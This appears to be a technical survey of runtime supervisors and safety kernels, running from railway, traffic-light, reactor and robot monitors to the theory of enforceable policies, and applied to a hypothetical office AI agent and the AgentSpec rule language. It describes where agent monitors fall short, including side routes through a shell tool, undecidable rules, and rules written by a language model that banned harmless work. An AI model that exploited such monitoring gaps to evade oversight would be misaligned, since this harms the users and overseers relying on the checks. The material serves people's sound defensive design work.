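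A safety bag differs from diverse programming, another technique in the standard, because it is written to a different specification. In diverse programming, several teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system compares their outputs. This catches many programming mistakes, but if the specification is wrong, every team may produce the same wrong answer. A safety bag can catch some of these errors because its developers start from a list of things that must not happen. It can also be much smaller, since it never has to work out what to do.

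The standard requires developers to qualify a safety bag's hardware and software to the appropriate safety integrity level, which limits how often a safety function may fail. A high level is hard to reach through operating experience alone. According to the standard's guidance on reusing software with a good record, it takes 690,000 runs with an unchanged specification to show with 99.9% confidence that a module fails less than once in 100,000 demands. A complicated controller that its makers revise every few months will probably never build up such a record. People can inspect a short list of rules directly, so it might not need one.

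Elsewhere, the standard describes AI systems that would forecast and correct faults while a machine is running, then refers the reader to a recommendation against them. But its reference for the safety bag is a 1986 conference paper on using AI techniques to improve software safety.

### What a small kernel can guarantee

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked how much a checker of this sort could guarantee. Computer security already had the security kernel, a small component that implements the reference monitor the US Air Force panel had proposed. Rushby concluded that a similar structure can rigorously guarantee that "certain faults of commission will not occur". A fault of commission is doing something wrong, such as moving points under a train, as opposed to failing to do something necessary, such as braking (a fault of omission).

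Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's argument in a compact form:

∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

Here op is any operation, inside or outside the kernel, and op* is the set of all sequences of such operations. P is the safety condition. The formula requires P to hold after every sequence α, including sequences that a faulty or malicious program might produce. If engineers can prove this, they do not need to know anything about the software outside the kernel.

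The same formula shows why a kernel cannot guarantee that needed actions happen. The set op* includes sequences in which the outside software never requests the needed action. If P requires a waiting car to get a green light, P is false for those sequences and the proof fails. An engineer could add a timer so that the kernel turns the light green without a request, but the kernel would then have to control when each direction goes. Each such addition makes the kernel more like the controller it was supposed to check, and harder to verify.

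Ammann concludes from the argument that the kernel must control the variables in the safety condition, and that events outside the kernel must not be able to make the condition false.

The office agent's payment rule meets both conditions if the supervisor holds the record of approvals and run_shell offers no other way to reach the bank. The rule "never pay a fraudster" fails the first condition because the payee's honesty is a variable the supervisor can't control or even read.

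### A kernel for traffic lights

Ammann tried the idea on traffic light controllers. These respond to road sensors, messages from other junctions and priority requests from emergency vehicles, and their source code can exceed 10 megabytes. Ammann's kernel has seven operations, three of which turn a light green, yellow or red in normal running. All other software has to call these operations to change a light.

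The kernel maintains four conditions:

- Of any two conflicting directions, at least one has a red light.
- A light may leave red only after the conflicting lights have been red for a set clearance time.
- A yellow light must last for a set time before it changes.
- After an error, the lights must flash for a minimum period before normal running can resume.

The first condition applies in every mode except the flashing one that the controller enters at start-up or after an error.

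The rules don't set a minimum time for a light to stay green. Ammann drafted such a rule, because the traffic-light standard sets a minimum, but then removed it. Cutting a green light short is inconvenient but not dangerous, and the rule would have blocked it even when an approaching ambulance made it necessary.

Writing the conditions formally also exposed a missing assumption. The original definition allowed a direction to conflict with itself, and such a direction would always have to be red. People reading the English version would not have considered this possibility, but the proof could not be completed without ruling it out.

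Ammann's four safety conditions also have a gap. To show what the kernel would catch, Ammann uses a faulty program that other researchers had analysed, in which the north-south light goes straight from green to red. None of the four conditions forbids this, because the one about yellow lights applies only to a light that is already yellow. The kernel would still have stopped it, because its only operation for turning a light red in normal running requires the light to be yellow first. A kernel that accepted any change satisfying the four conditions would have allowed it.

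American traffic lights already had a safety device, the Malfunction Management Unit, which monitors the controller's outputs from outside and forces the lights to flash if they conflict. It can catch a short circuit that lights two greens at once, which a kernel inside the controller would miss. But it applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds to every junction. If a traffic engineer sets 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of clearance at a dangerous junction, the total should be 6 seconds, but the unit would accept 5. The kernel can use the engineer's figures, so it would reject 5 seconds.

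Ammann recommends keeping both. Designers of agent supervisors face the same choice of where to check. Tool calls reveal more about what the agent is trying to do, while network or operating system activity shows more of what actually happens.

### Eighty-five policies for a magnet and a reactor

Knight and Wika, in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, looked at how many of a real machine's safety requirements a kernel could enforce. They studied an experimental device for brain surgery and the University of Virginia's 2-megawatt research reactor. The surgical device uses six superconducting electromagnets to pull a small magnet through the brain to a tumour while X-ray cameras track it. From an analysis of what could go wrong, they identified 42 safety policies for the surgical device and, provisionally, 43 for the reactor.

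They followed Rushby's design, in which the kernel controls all access to the devices and enforces its policies whatever the application does. Several earlier designs were also called kernels, but their safety services worked only if the application used them properly. A check outside an AI model differs from advice in its prompt in the same way.

Their policies differ in how much work they leave to a kernel:

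| Policy | Machine | What a kernel has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A requested coil current must be between −100 and +100 amps | Surgery | Refuse the command |
| An X-ray source must be off for 0.2 seconds before it is switched on | Surgery | Remember a time and refuse the command |
| The total X-ray dose in an operation must be below 100 millirem | Surgery | Keep a running total and refuse the command |
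| If the seed moves faster than 2.0 mm per second, the coil currents must go to zero | Surgery | Read a sensor and act |
| If cooling flow falls below 3,400 litres per minute, the reactor must shut down | Reactor | Read a sensor and act |
| The regulating rod must be adjusted at least once per second, based on reactor power | Reactor | Detect a missed adjustment, or take over the control |

For the policies on current, timing and dose, the kernel only refuses commands. To enforce the limits on seed speed and cooling flow, it must act, which seems to go beyond preventing faults of commission. It can do so because the necessary action, cutting the current or dropping the control rods, is the same whatever the main software's goal and needs no judgement. Supervising the regulating rod is harder because a kernel can detect that an adjustment is late and shut the reactor down, but it cannot make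 the right adjustment without containing its own controller.

Policies that rely on sensors are also only as good as the sensors. The surgical device sensibly cuts the current if the vision system cannot find the moving seed. That policy would not help if the vision system reported the wrong position, just as a correct interlocking could not prevent the crash at Clapham Junction.

Knight and Wika sorted the policies into 12 categories by where each one intervenes in the chain of causes. They planned a prototype that would enforce the six categories closest to the physical devices, because the devices are what hurt people. These included policies on device failures and software errors. They left out others, including policies on operator input, stored configuration data and the information shown to the operator. They expected smaller benefits from these, and the extra policies would have made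 the kernel slower, more expensive and harder to assure. They did not argue that a kernel could never enforce them.

This choice is reasonable, but it still allows a serious accident. If someone loaded the wrong patient's images, the device could move the seed to the wrong part of the brain slowly, with modest currents and a small dose of X-rays, and satisfy every policy in the table for that machine. An office agent fails in the same way when it makes a properly approved payment on a forged invoice.

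Encouragingly, the two machines needed policies of very similar form, although they have almost nothing else in common. Most differences were in details such as limits and device names, which Knight and Wika treated as parameters. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, they describe a translator that generates a kernel from such parameters, and note that a realistic kernel has to run alongside a lot of software that is unreliable or of unknown quality. This work makes a good case that safety kernels are feasible, but like Ammann's traffic light, it provides no record of years in service.

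### Robots that were safe but not useful

A railway interlocking can turn all signals red and wait for staff to fix the problem, but a robot that stops whenever its supervisor is uncertain may never finish a job, and there may be nobody nearby to restart it. Many earlier robot monitors could do little except cut the power. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a French laboratory, therefore developed a method that searches for rules that are both safe and permissive. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet, Waeselynck and colleagues, 2018) presents the method, called the Safety Monitoring Framework, and *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) examines cases where it failed to find a solution.

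The method begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers turn each hazard that the monitor could prevent into an invariant, such as "the speed must stay below the maximum". A state that violates the invariant is catastrophic. Because a robot takes time to respond, the engineers also define a safety margin, such as a band of speeds just below the maximum. States within the margin are warning states, and the robot must pass through one before it can reach a catastrophic state. The engineers calculate the size of the margin from the worst case for how quickly the robot's state can change, how long the monitor takes to detect a warning state, and how long its response takes to work.

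Engineers then list what the monitor can do. Some interventions change the robot's state, like braking, and others only prevent a change, like locking a joint. A search program assigns interventions to warning states and uses a model checker to test each combination. To be safe, the rules must make every catastrophic state unreachable. To be permissive, they must satisfy

AG(EF(s)) for every non-catastrophic state s.

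EF(s) means that some path leads to s, and AG means that this is true from every state the robot can reach. The monitor may block some routes between harmless states, but it must leave at least one open. Without this requirement, the search could produce a monitor that keeps the brakes on forever.

A manufacturing robot from Kuka shows how safety and permissiveness can conflict. The robot has an arm on a mobile platform, and the arm must not be extended while the platform is moving faster than a set limit. Masson found that when braking was the only intervention, the rules could be safe but not permissive.

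In a simplified version, the platform is slow, near the speed limit or above it, and the arm is folded or extended. Only driving above the limit with the arm extended is catastrophic. If the arm is already extended, the monitor can brake when the speed gets near the limit. If the arm is folded and the platform is already above the limit, braking may be too slow, because the arm can extend before the platform has slowed down. A monitor that can only brake therefore has to do so near the limit whatever the arm's position, so the robot can never drive above the limit, even with its arm folded.

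If the monitor can also hold the arm in place, it can let the robot drive fast and keep the arm folded until the robot slows down. The robot can then reach all five harmless combinations. In Masson's study, too, adding a second intervention let the search find rules that were both safe and permissive. The rule did not change, but the monitor blocked less legitimate work because it could respond more precisely.

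Sterela's airport robot, which measures runway lamps, had a similar problem with prohibited zones. Stopping the robot at the edge of a zone keeps it out, but it then cannot drive away. Here Masson relaxed the permissiveness requirement. Engineers can specify the functions a robot needs, or accept that it will lose some of them after an intervention. A weaker requirement, EF(s), is only that each harmless state be reachable from the starting state, so it permits an emergency stop that the robot cannot undo.

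LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that when the search finds no solution, it is often because the standard permissiveness requirement is very demanding. The group has applied the method to the two industrial robots above and to a third, by Kuhn, that feeds livestock. It has also added tools that diagnose why a set of rules is too restrictive and suggest new interventions.

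Rules that work separately can also conflict. Masson's example is a self-driving car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In heavy traffic, both conditions may hold at once. SMOF searches for rules one invariant at a time, so engineers need a final check that the combined rules are consistent. Supervisors that only refuse commands avoid this problem because two refusals never contradict each other, but together they may leave the controller with no permitted action.

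### Taking the controls from a pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, supervises a human controller. The US Air Force began fielding it on F-16 fighters in 2014 and later added it to the F-35. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Fighter pilots can pass out in hard turns, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain.

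The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It does not assess how well the pilot is flying. It does nothing while this escape would still clear the ground with room to spare. If the last chance to escape is about to pass and the pilot has not acted, it takes control, flies the manoeuvre and gives control back.

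Its designers put their requirements in a strict order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, even though that is the system's purpose, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Acting at the last moment keeps false blocks rare but leaves very little margin if the map or the aircraft's position is wrong.

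By the early 2020s, the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. This is stronger evidence than a count of installations, because each save is a specific flight in which the system pulled up an aircraft that was diving towards the ground. A few of those pilots might have recovered by themselves, but an unconscious pilot could not have.

### Few variables, a known response and a list of hazards

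These supervisors, like ordinary interlockings, had to monitor only a few physical quantities. Auto GCAS, for example, needs the aircraft's motion and position and the shape of the ground. Such quantities have a fixed meaning, and a sensor can usually measure them. Physics also limits how fast they can change. A platform must pass through every speed between slow and fast, so SMOF's engineers can calculate a margin. An agent's actions have no equivalent limit, since a single call can take a database from intact to deleted.

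The designers also knew a safe response, which was not always to stop. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Auto GCAS needs a manoeuvre. Stopping can be wrong even for robots on the ground. Masson cites research showing that most injuries in accidents between people and robots came from crushing someone against an object, in which case a robot that shuts down keeps the person trapped. Designers need to work out and test the response in advance so that the supervisor doesn't have to invent one during an emergency. For an office agent, refusing a payment before it leaves the account is usually a good response. But if the agent has already cancelled one caterer and is about to pay the replacement, refusing the payment could leave the user with none.

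Finally, the rules came from a systematic search for hazards. Knight and Wika worked backwards from possible accidents to their causes. *Risk reduction of experimental autonomous vehicles* describes how a French laboratory, as part of a study of adding a safety bag, analysed the ways its self-driving cars could fail and rated how severe each failure would be. SMOF uses HAZOP, a method in which analysts ask what would happen if each step of the intended operation went wrong in standard ways, such as happening too late, going too far or not happening at all.

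Analysts could do the same for send_money. The agent might pay too much, pay the wrong person, pay twice or pay late, and analysts could write a rule for each error. The method helps much less with run_shell, because it starts from a description of what each step should do, and a tool that runs any program has no such description.

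## Which constraints can a supervisor enforce by watching actions?

Rushby argued that a small kernel can stop a program from doing something wrong but cannot make it do something necessary. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved this for every supervisor that can only watch a system's actions and halt the system. Later researchers asked what changes if the supervisor can also delay or add actions, or if it cannot prevent some events. The results depend only on the form of a rule, so they apply to the office agent whatever language model it runs on. Some rules cannot be enforced as written, however good the engineering.

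### Safety and liveness

The theory allows infinite traces as well as finite ones, because a server, for example, should keep running indefinitely.

Schneider defines a policy as a condition on T, the set of all traces that a system could produce. Some policies come down to a test P on one trace at a time:

T satisfies the policy ⇔ ∀σ ∈ T: P(σ)

This means the system is acceptable exactly when every trace σ it could produce passes the test. Such a policy is called a property. The payment rule is a property because an auditor can check each run of the agent on its own. A rule that the agent's passwords be evenly spread over all possible passwords is not a property, because checking it requires comparing passwords across runs. A supervisor sees only the run in progress, so it can enforce only properties.

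Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give formal definitions of safety and liveness. Here σ′ ≤ σ means that σ′ is a beginning of σ, possibly the whole of it. P is a safety property if

∀σ: ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃ finite σ′ ≤ σ: ∀τ ≥ σ′: ¬P(τ)

In words, every trace that violates the constraint has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the agent makes an unapproved payment, the trace permanently violates the payment rule, even if the bank later returns the money.

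P is a liveness property if

∀ finite σ: ∃τ ≥ σ: P(τ)

P is a liveness property if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation satisfies P. The rule that every request eventually gets an answer is a liveness property because, however long the agent has ignored a request, it could still answer it next.

Every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. In "Pay the caterer, but only with my approval", the safety property is that no payment happens without approval, and the liveness property is that the caterer eventually gets paid. A supervisor can enforce the first by blocking unapproved payments, but it can't ensure that the agent pays.

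### What a supervisor can enforce by halting

Schneider's monitors check each step just before it happens and either allow it or terminate the system. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property.

The proof depends on what "enforce" means. Ligatti and colleagues require a supervisor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through satisfies the property, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change any trace that already satisfies the property. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) points out that soundness alone is a weak requirement, because a supervisor that refuses everything can meet it.

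Now suppose a halting monitor enforces P, and let σ be any trace that violates P. The monitor must halt σ after finitely many steps, or else all of σ would occur. Let σ′ be the part of σ up to and including the action the monitor refused. The monitor cannot see later actions, so its decision depended only on σ′, and it would refuse the same action in every trace that begins with σ′. If any of those traces satisfied P, halting it would violate transparency. So no continuation of σ′ satisfies P, and P is a safety property.

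A supervisor can never enforce a liveness property by halting the agent. If it halts an agent that has an unanswered request, it guarantees that the request will never be answered, which is the violation it was supposed to prevent. Schneider uses a shop to illustrate the closest rule that a monitor can enforce. Once a customer has paid, the seller may take no action except delivering the service. This is a safety property, but the seller can still keep the money by doing nothing. A supervisor could likewise stop the office agent from starting other work while a request is open, but this would not make the agent answer.

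Most supervisors for agents refuse a single call and let the agent try something else. Schneider found that this option does not let a supervisor enforce more policies. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a similar result for agents that use tools. If a supervisor must decide on each irreversible call before the call runs, and must leave compliant behaviour unchanged, it can enforce only safety properties.

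### An automaton for the payment rule

Schneider describes safety properties with security automata, which are diagrams of states and permitted moves. The supervisor keeps track of the current state and blocks any action for which the diagram has no move. For one payee p and one amount a, the payment rule needs two states:

```
                     approve(p, a)
    +-------------+ ---------------> +----------+
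--> | No approval |                  | Approved |
    +-------------+ <--------------- +----------+
                    send_money(p, a)
```

The automaton starts in "No approval". That state has no arrow for send_money(p, a), so the supervisor blocks the payment. The supervisor permits every other action not shown in the diagram, and these actions do not change the state.

Whoever draws the automaton has to decide whether one approval covers more than one payment, which the English rule left open. In this version, a payment uses up the approval. If send_money led back to "Approved" instead, one approval would let the agent pay the caterer 480 every day.

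A separate diagram for every possible payee and amount would be impractical, so Schneider also lets an automaton store its state in variables. This constraint needs only one variable, a set S of unused approvals. When the user approves a payment of amount a to payee p, the supervisor adds the pair (p, a) to S. It allows send_money(p, a) only if the pair is in S, and then removes the pair. The agent must not be able to write to S.

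A supervisor can enforce two rules at once by running an automaton for each and blocking any action that either automaton rejects. Designers can therefore write and check the rules separately.

The labels on an automaton's arrows are harder to get right than its states. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this rule has only two states, but it captures the rule only if its "send" label covers every way to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". An office agent with run_shell can send messages in many ways.

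### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can suppress actions and insert others. They call this kind of monitor an edit automaton.

Suppose the office agent must either pay the caterer's deposit and send a confirming email, or do neither. A payment without an email breaks the rule, but the agent can still repair the trace by sending the email, so the rule is not a safety property. When the agent tries to pay, a halting monitor must either allow the payment, though the email may never follow, or stop an agent that may have been about to send it. An edit automaton instead holds the payment back, reports to the agent that it went through, and releases both the payment and the email once the agent writes the email.

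This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. For every infinite trace σ, a renewal property satisfies

P(σ) ⇔ infinitely many finite beginnings of σ satisfy P

Under a renewal property, an infinite trace is good exactly when it keeps returning to points where everything so far is acceptable. At each of these points, the automaton can release the actions it has been holding. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that if a program does anything, it must eventually run an audit.

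An edit automaton still cannot enforce the rule that every request eventually gets an answer if requests overlap. Suppose the agent receives requests 1 and 2, answers 1, receives 3, answers 2, receives 4, and so on forever. Every request gets an answer, but after the first one arrives, at least one is always open. The trace therefore never reaches an acceptable point, and the automaton would hold back the agent's answers forever. Ligatti and colleagues make the same argument about programs that open and close resources.

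The pretence is also hard to maintain with an agent. If the agent calls get_transactions after a pretended payment, the supervisor has to either invent an account history or reveal that the payment never happened. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait to see what the program does with the reply, because there will be no reply. Ray proves that a supervisor deciding on irreversible calls one by one can enforce strictly less than an edit automaton can, using a rule, much like the deposit rule, that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation.

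Holding back an agent's actions is more practical when nothing outside the agent has to respond in the meantime. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes suppressing a language model's text before release, which delays the reader only briefly.

In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) raised a more basic objection. An earlier paper on edit automata used the example of a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. It gave a hand-drawn automaton for this rule and a general method for building one, but Bielova and Massacci found that the two automata behave differently. Suppose a customer takes one apple, browses without paying, and then properly buys two. The hand-drawn automaton issues a warning and allows the later sale. The automaton built by the general method outputs nothing, because the early mistake has made the whole sequence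 invalid.

The definition of enforcement accepts both automata because it requires only that the output be valid and that valid input pass unchanged. It does not specify how to repair invalid input. Two supervisors could both provably enforce the payment rule even if one asks the user about an unapproved payment and the other silently discards everything the agent does afterwards. Designers therefore have to specify the response to a violation separately.

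### Events that a supervisor can only observe

Schneider noticed that some safety properties are also unenforceable. A rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a finite trace can show that a wait was too long. But a monitor cannot prevent a violation, because it cannot stop time.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can prevent, and ones it can only observe. If the office agent's supervisor has complete mediation, all the agent's tool calls are controllable. The supervisor can only observe clock ticks, incoming messages and the bank's decisions.

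They proved that a supervisor can enforce a property exactly when three conditions hold. First, the empty trace must be acceptable. Second, a computer must always be able to decide whether a finite trace can still be part of an acceptable one. Third, every bad trace must have a finite beginning that no continuation can put right, as safety requires, and that beginning must not end in an event the supervisor can only observe. This means the supervisor could always have blocked the action that made the violation final.

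The rule "no payment once the account is frozen" passes this test. The supervisor cannot prevent the freeze, but only a payment can break the rule, and the supervisor can block payments. Basin and colleagues give an example of the same form, a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure. But the supervisor must learn about the freeze. If the bank's notice takes a minute to arrive, a payment can go through in that minute, so the rule the supervisor enforces is "no payment once the notice has arrived".

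A supervisor cannot enforce the rule "every request answered within 24 hours" by blocking actions. The agent can still satisfy the rule by answering just before the deadline. If it doesn't answer, the passing of the deadline causes the violation, and the supervisor has no action to block.

Counting steps instead of hours would make the rule enforceable, as Schneider notes about waiting times, but it wouldn't ensure an answer. If the agent must answer within 50 tool calls, the supervisor can enforce the limit by stopping the agent after the fiftieth, even if it hasn't answered the person who wrote to it.

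A supervisor can meet a real deadline if it can also make events happen. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies these ideas to European data-protection law, labels events as observable, suppressable or causable. If replies are causable, the office agent's supervisor can wait 23 hours and then send a standard message itself. This satisfies the rule as written, but "we have received your message" is probably not what the sender wanted. A reactor's supervisor can always fall back on a shutdown, but no single reply is right for every message.

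### The most permissive supervisor

In the 1980s, control engineers working on factories and communication networks separated controllable from uncontrollable events. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham asked which supervisor satisfies a specification while forbidding as little as possible. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that without the second requirement, disabling every controllable event would often be a trivial solution.

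Let L be the set of all event sequences that the system can produce, K the set that the specification permits, and U the set of uncontrollable events. If K contains every beginning of its own sequences, a supervisor can achieve exactly K when

KU ∩ L ⊆ K

KU is the set of sequences formed by adding one uncontrollable event to the end of a permitted sequence. The formula requires that if such an event can actually happen after a permitted sequence, the result is also permitted. Ramadge and Wonham call a K that meets this condition controllable. If K is not controllable, the supervisor has to forbid some permitted sequences because they could lead to forbidden ones that it cannot prevent. The union of controllable sets is always controllable, so K has a single largest controllable subset, and the most permissive supervisor allows exactly that subset.

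For example, suppose the constraint is that no payment may be in transit when the bank freezes the account. The supervisor controls when the agent submits a payment, but not when the bank settles it or freezes the account. If a freeze can come at any moment, every submission risks a violation, so even the most permissive supervisor has to block all payments. But suppose the bank always announces a freeze and settles outstanding payments before it takes effect. The supervisor can then allow every payment until the announcement. A better model of the bank therefore lets the supervisor enforce the same constraint while allowing nearly all payments instead of none. Approach locking on railways follows similar reasoning, with the approaching train as the uncontrollable event.

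When a supervisor cannot see every action, there may be no single most permissive supervisor. Suppose an agent must not pay an invoice it has edited, and the supervisor can allow or forbid edits to the invoice file but cannot see whether the agent has made any. The supervisor can forbid editing and allow the payment, or allow editing and block the payment. Neither choice is more permissive than the other, and allowing both would be unsafe.

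In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) derive a general rule for AI agents that must act on incomplete observations. Given a list of possible situations, the most permissive sound guard allows an action only if it is acceptable in every situation that matches what the guard observes. In their example, an agent helps someone renew a passport. The application passes a check, and then the applicant changes a required field, but the old "passed" message remains in the agent's context. A guard that sees only this message cannot tell the old draft from the new one, so it must block the submission of either. Better observation reduces false blocks without weakening the rule. If the guard could also see when the last edit happened, it could allow the submission whenever the check was more recent.

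The theory is harder to apply when nobody can write down L. Even in a factory, ten machines with five states each have almost ten million joint states. For an agent with a shell, the cautious choice is to assume that any sequence of calls is possible, as Rushby did for software outside the kernel. The resulting supervisor is the most permissive one only under that assumption, so it may block work that a supervisor built on a more accurate model would allow.

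### Predicting what a program will do

Suppose the office agent must not run any program that would erase the backup. This is a safety property, and the supervisor can block run_shell. But to apply the rule, the supervisor has to predict whether a program would erase the backup, and no method can predict this correctly for every program.

To see why, suppose a script runs a calculation Q that touches no files, then deletes the backup. The script deletes the backup if and only if Q finishes. A supervisor that could always predict whether such a script would delete the backup could also determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. A language model acting as the supervisor is also a program, so it has the same limit.

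Not every program is hard to judge, however. A supervisor can approve only the programs it can show to be harmless, which keeps the rule sound but blocks some legitimate programs. Schneider mentions a technique in which each program comes with a proof of its own safety, so the supervisor only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

Another option is to change the rule from "run no program that would erase the backup" to "do not erase the backup". An operating-system supervisor can then let the program start and refuse the deletion if the program attempts it, so it only has to recognise an action that is about to happen. Sandboxes, which limit what a running program can reach, use the same approach. The disadvantage is that the refusal comes later, so a program may stop halfway through a job and leave files in a mess.

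Some questions about the rules themselves are also undecidable. Ray considers whether a computer can check that a set of rules can block anything at all, which would help catch mistakes. No general method exists if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A more limited language avoids the problem and can still express spending caps and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. Similarly, Basin and colleagues found that a computer can always decide whether a rule is enforceable if the rule is written as an automaton with finitely many states, but not if the automaton also has an unlimited stack of memory. These results are a good reason to keep the rule language simple.

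### Leaks and sets of traces

Whether an email breaks the rule "No customer data leaked" can depend on what the agent would have written if the customer's file had been different, which the trace does not show. Suppose the agent reads a customer's file and then writes to a supplier, "Let's meet on Tuesday." If it would have written "Thursday" for a customer with no debts, the supplier can learn about the debts from the day of the meeting. If it would have written "Tuesday" whatever was in the file, the same email reveals nothing.

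One strict version of the rule compares pairs of traces:

∀σ, τ ∈ T: σ and τ have the same public inputs ⇒ σ and τ have the same public outputs

In words, changing only the secret data never changes what outsiders see. (Language models often respond differently to identical inputs, so a realistic version would compare how often each output occurs.)

This rule is not a property. Suppose that in one trace the file contains debts and the email says "Tuesday", and in another the file contains no debts and the email says "Thursday". A system that could produce only one of these traces would satisfy the rule, because its output never varies. If the rule were a property, each trace would therefore pass by itself, and a system that could produce both would pass too. But that system's email reveals whether the file contains debts, which breaks the rule.

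According to Schneider, monitors that are said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule. The ban on sending messages after reading a file is one such rule. It is a safety property, and a monitor needs only two states to enforce it. If the labels cover every way of reading and sending, the ban prevents the file from influencing any message. But it would also stop an office agent from replying to the caterer after opening a customer's file, even if the reply had nothing to do with the customer. Provenance tracking, which records where each value came from, can make the rule less restrictive.

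### Eight rules for the office agent

The table applies these results to eight rules that someone might write for the office agent. It assumes the supervisor has complete mediation, which run_shell makes hard to achieve.

| Rule | Form | Enforceable by blocking? | What the supervisor needs, or could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files only inside one folder | Safety | Yes | See the true location of every file the agent deletes |
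| Pay only after approval | Safety | Yes | Keep a record of approvals that the agent cannot edit |
| Make no payment once the account is frozen | Safety, with a freeze it can only observe | Yes, once notice arrives | Get prompt notice from the bank |
| Answer every request eventually | Liveness | No | Refuse other work while a request is open |
| Answer every request within 24 hours | Safety, but a clock tick completes the violation | No | Send a reply itself before the deadline |
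| Run no program that would erase the backup | Safety, but undecidable | Not exactly | Block the deletion when the program attempts it |
| Leak no customer data | Condition on sets of traces | Not exactly | Block outgoing messages after the agent reads customer data |
| Send no misleading email | Safety, if someone can judge each email | Only as reliably as the judge | Have a person or a second model review each email |

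The rule on misleading emails has the right form, because the supervisor can block send_email and an email can't be unsent. But the supervisor has no reliable test of whether a given email is misleading. For such cases, Ray first proves what a supervisor could enforce if it always received the correct answer, then separately analyses judges that make mistakes. This rule would be as enforceable as the payment rule if the judge were perfect. Because real judges make mistakes, the supervisor will let some misleading emails through and block some honest ones, and a stricter threshold reduces the first error but increases the second.

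## How are rules about single tool calls written, and how well do they work?

The automaton for the payment rule has two states because the supervisor has to remember whether the user approved a payment. A rule about a single tool call needs only one state because the supervisor checks only the tool's name and arguments, not what happened earlier. Such rules are quick to check and fairly easy to read, and researchers and companies have built several constraint systems for agents around them.

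### Trigger, check and enforcement in AgentSpec

Rules in AgentSpec, the language that Wang and colleagues designed, have three parts. One of their examples covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the supervisor evaluate the rule, in this case a transfer the agent is about to make. A trigger can also be a change in the agent's surroundings, such as rain starting while a car is driving. The check is a list of conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply (the exclamation mark means "not"). The last part is the supervisor's response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or tell the agent's model which rule it broke and have it plan something else. Replanning leaves the decision to the model, so it protects the user only if the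 supervisor also checks the new plan.

A call that matches no rule goes ahead, so a set of AgentSpec rules is a forbidden list.

The transfer rule is short because a separate Python function, is_to_family_member, handles the difficult part, checking whether the recipient is a family member. In the example, the user regularly sends money to a son called Bob, and a new colleague might have the same name. If the function compares only names, the agent can pay the colleague without asking anyone.

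### How well AgentSpec's rules worked

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot and drive a car. They used one set of rules written by people and another written by o1, an OpenAI model that was among the strongest at the time.

| Agent | Test | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 risky instructions | 25 rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | Caught 87% of risky code |
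| Household robot | 250 risky tasks | 12 rules prevented every hazard | Caught 71% of hazards |
| Driving | 8 scenarios that lead to traffic violations | 6 rules prevented every violation | Prevented violations in 5 scenarios |

For the code agent, Wang and colleagues report that the first set of rules caught over 90% of unsafe cases, but the rules flagged 333 of 422 cases, which is 79%. The higher figure fits if we leave out two categories in which the agent never wrote the requested bug. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 of the 333 run because they were harmless. About one flag in six was a false alarm, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky. The test has no ordinary programming tasks, so it cannot show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

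The robot test includes safe tasks as well as risky ones. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the risky tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so it failed about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it could otherwise complete. That seems a reasonable trade-off for avoiding fires and electric shocks. A single rule, which let the robot pour liquids only onto listed objects such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 risky tasks.

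The perfect driving score is weaker evidence because the rules came from earlier work on the same eight scenarios, so the test mainly shows that AgentSpec can express them. These rules also adjust the car's behaviour instead of blocking it. For example, when the vehicle in front is less than 10 metres away, the supervisor changes settings such as the following distance.

The rules that o1 wrote were often too narrow or too broad. After seeing examples of protected system files, it wrote rules for those files and missed similar ones. A vague guideline about unsafe pouring led it to ban pouring altogether, which would stop a robot from watering a plant. One of its driving rules made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. Wang and colleagues present the precision of o1's robot rules as the share of risky tasks the rules stopped. That share is actually the recall, which was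 only 71%.

Evaluating the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' runs lasted about 10 to 25 seconds. Asking the user or a language model takes much longer than evaluating the conditions.

### The payment rule in Progent

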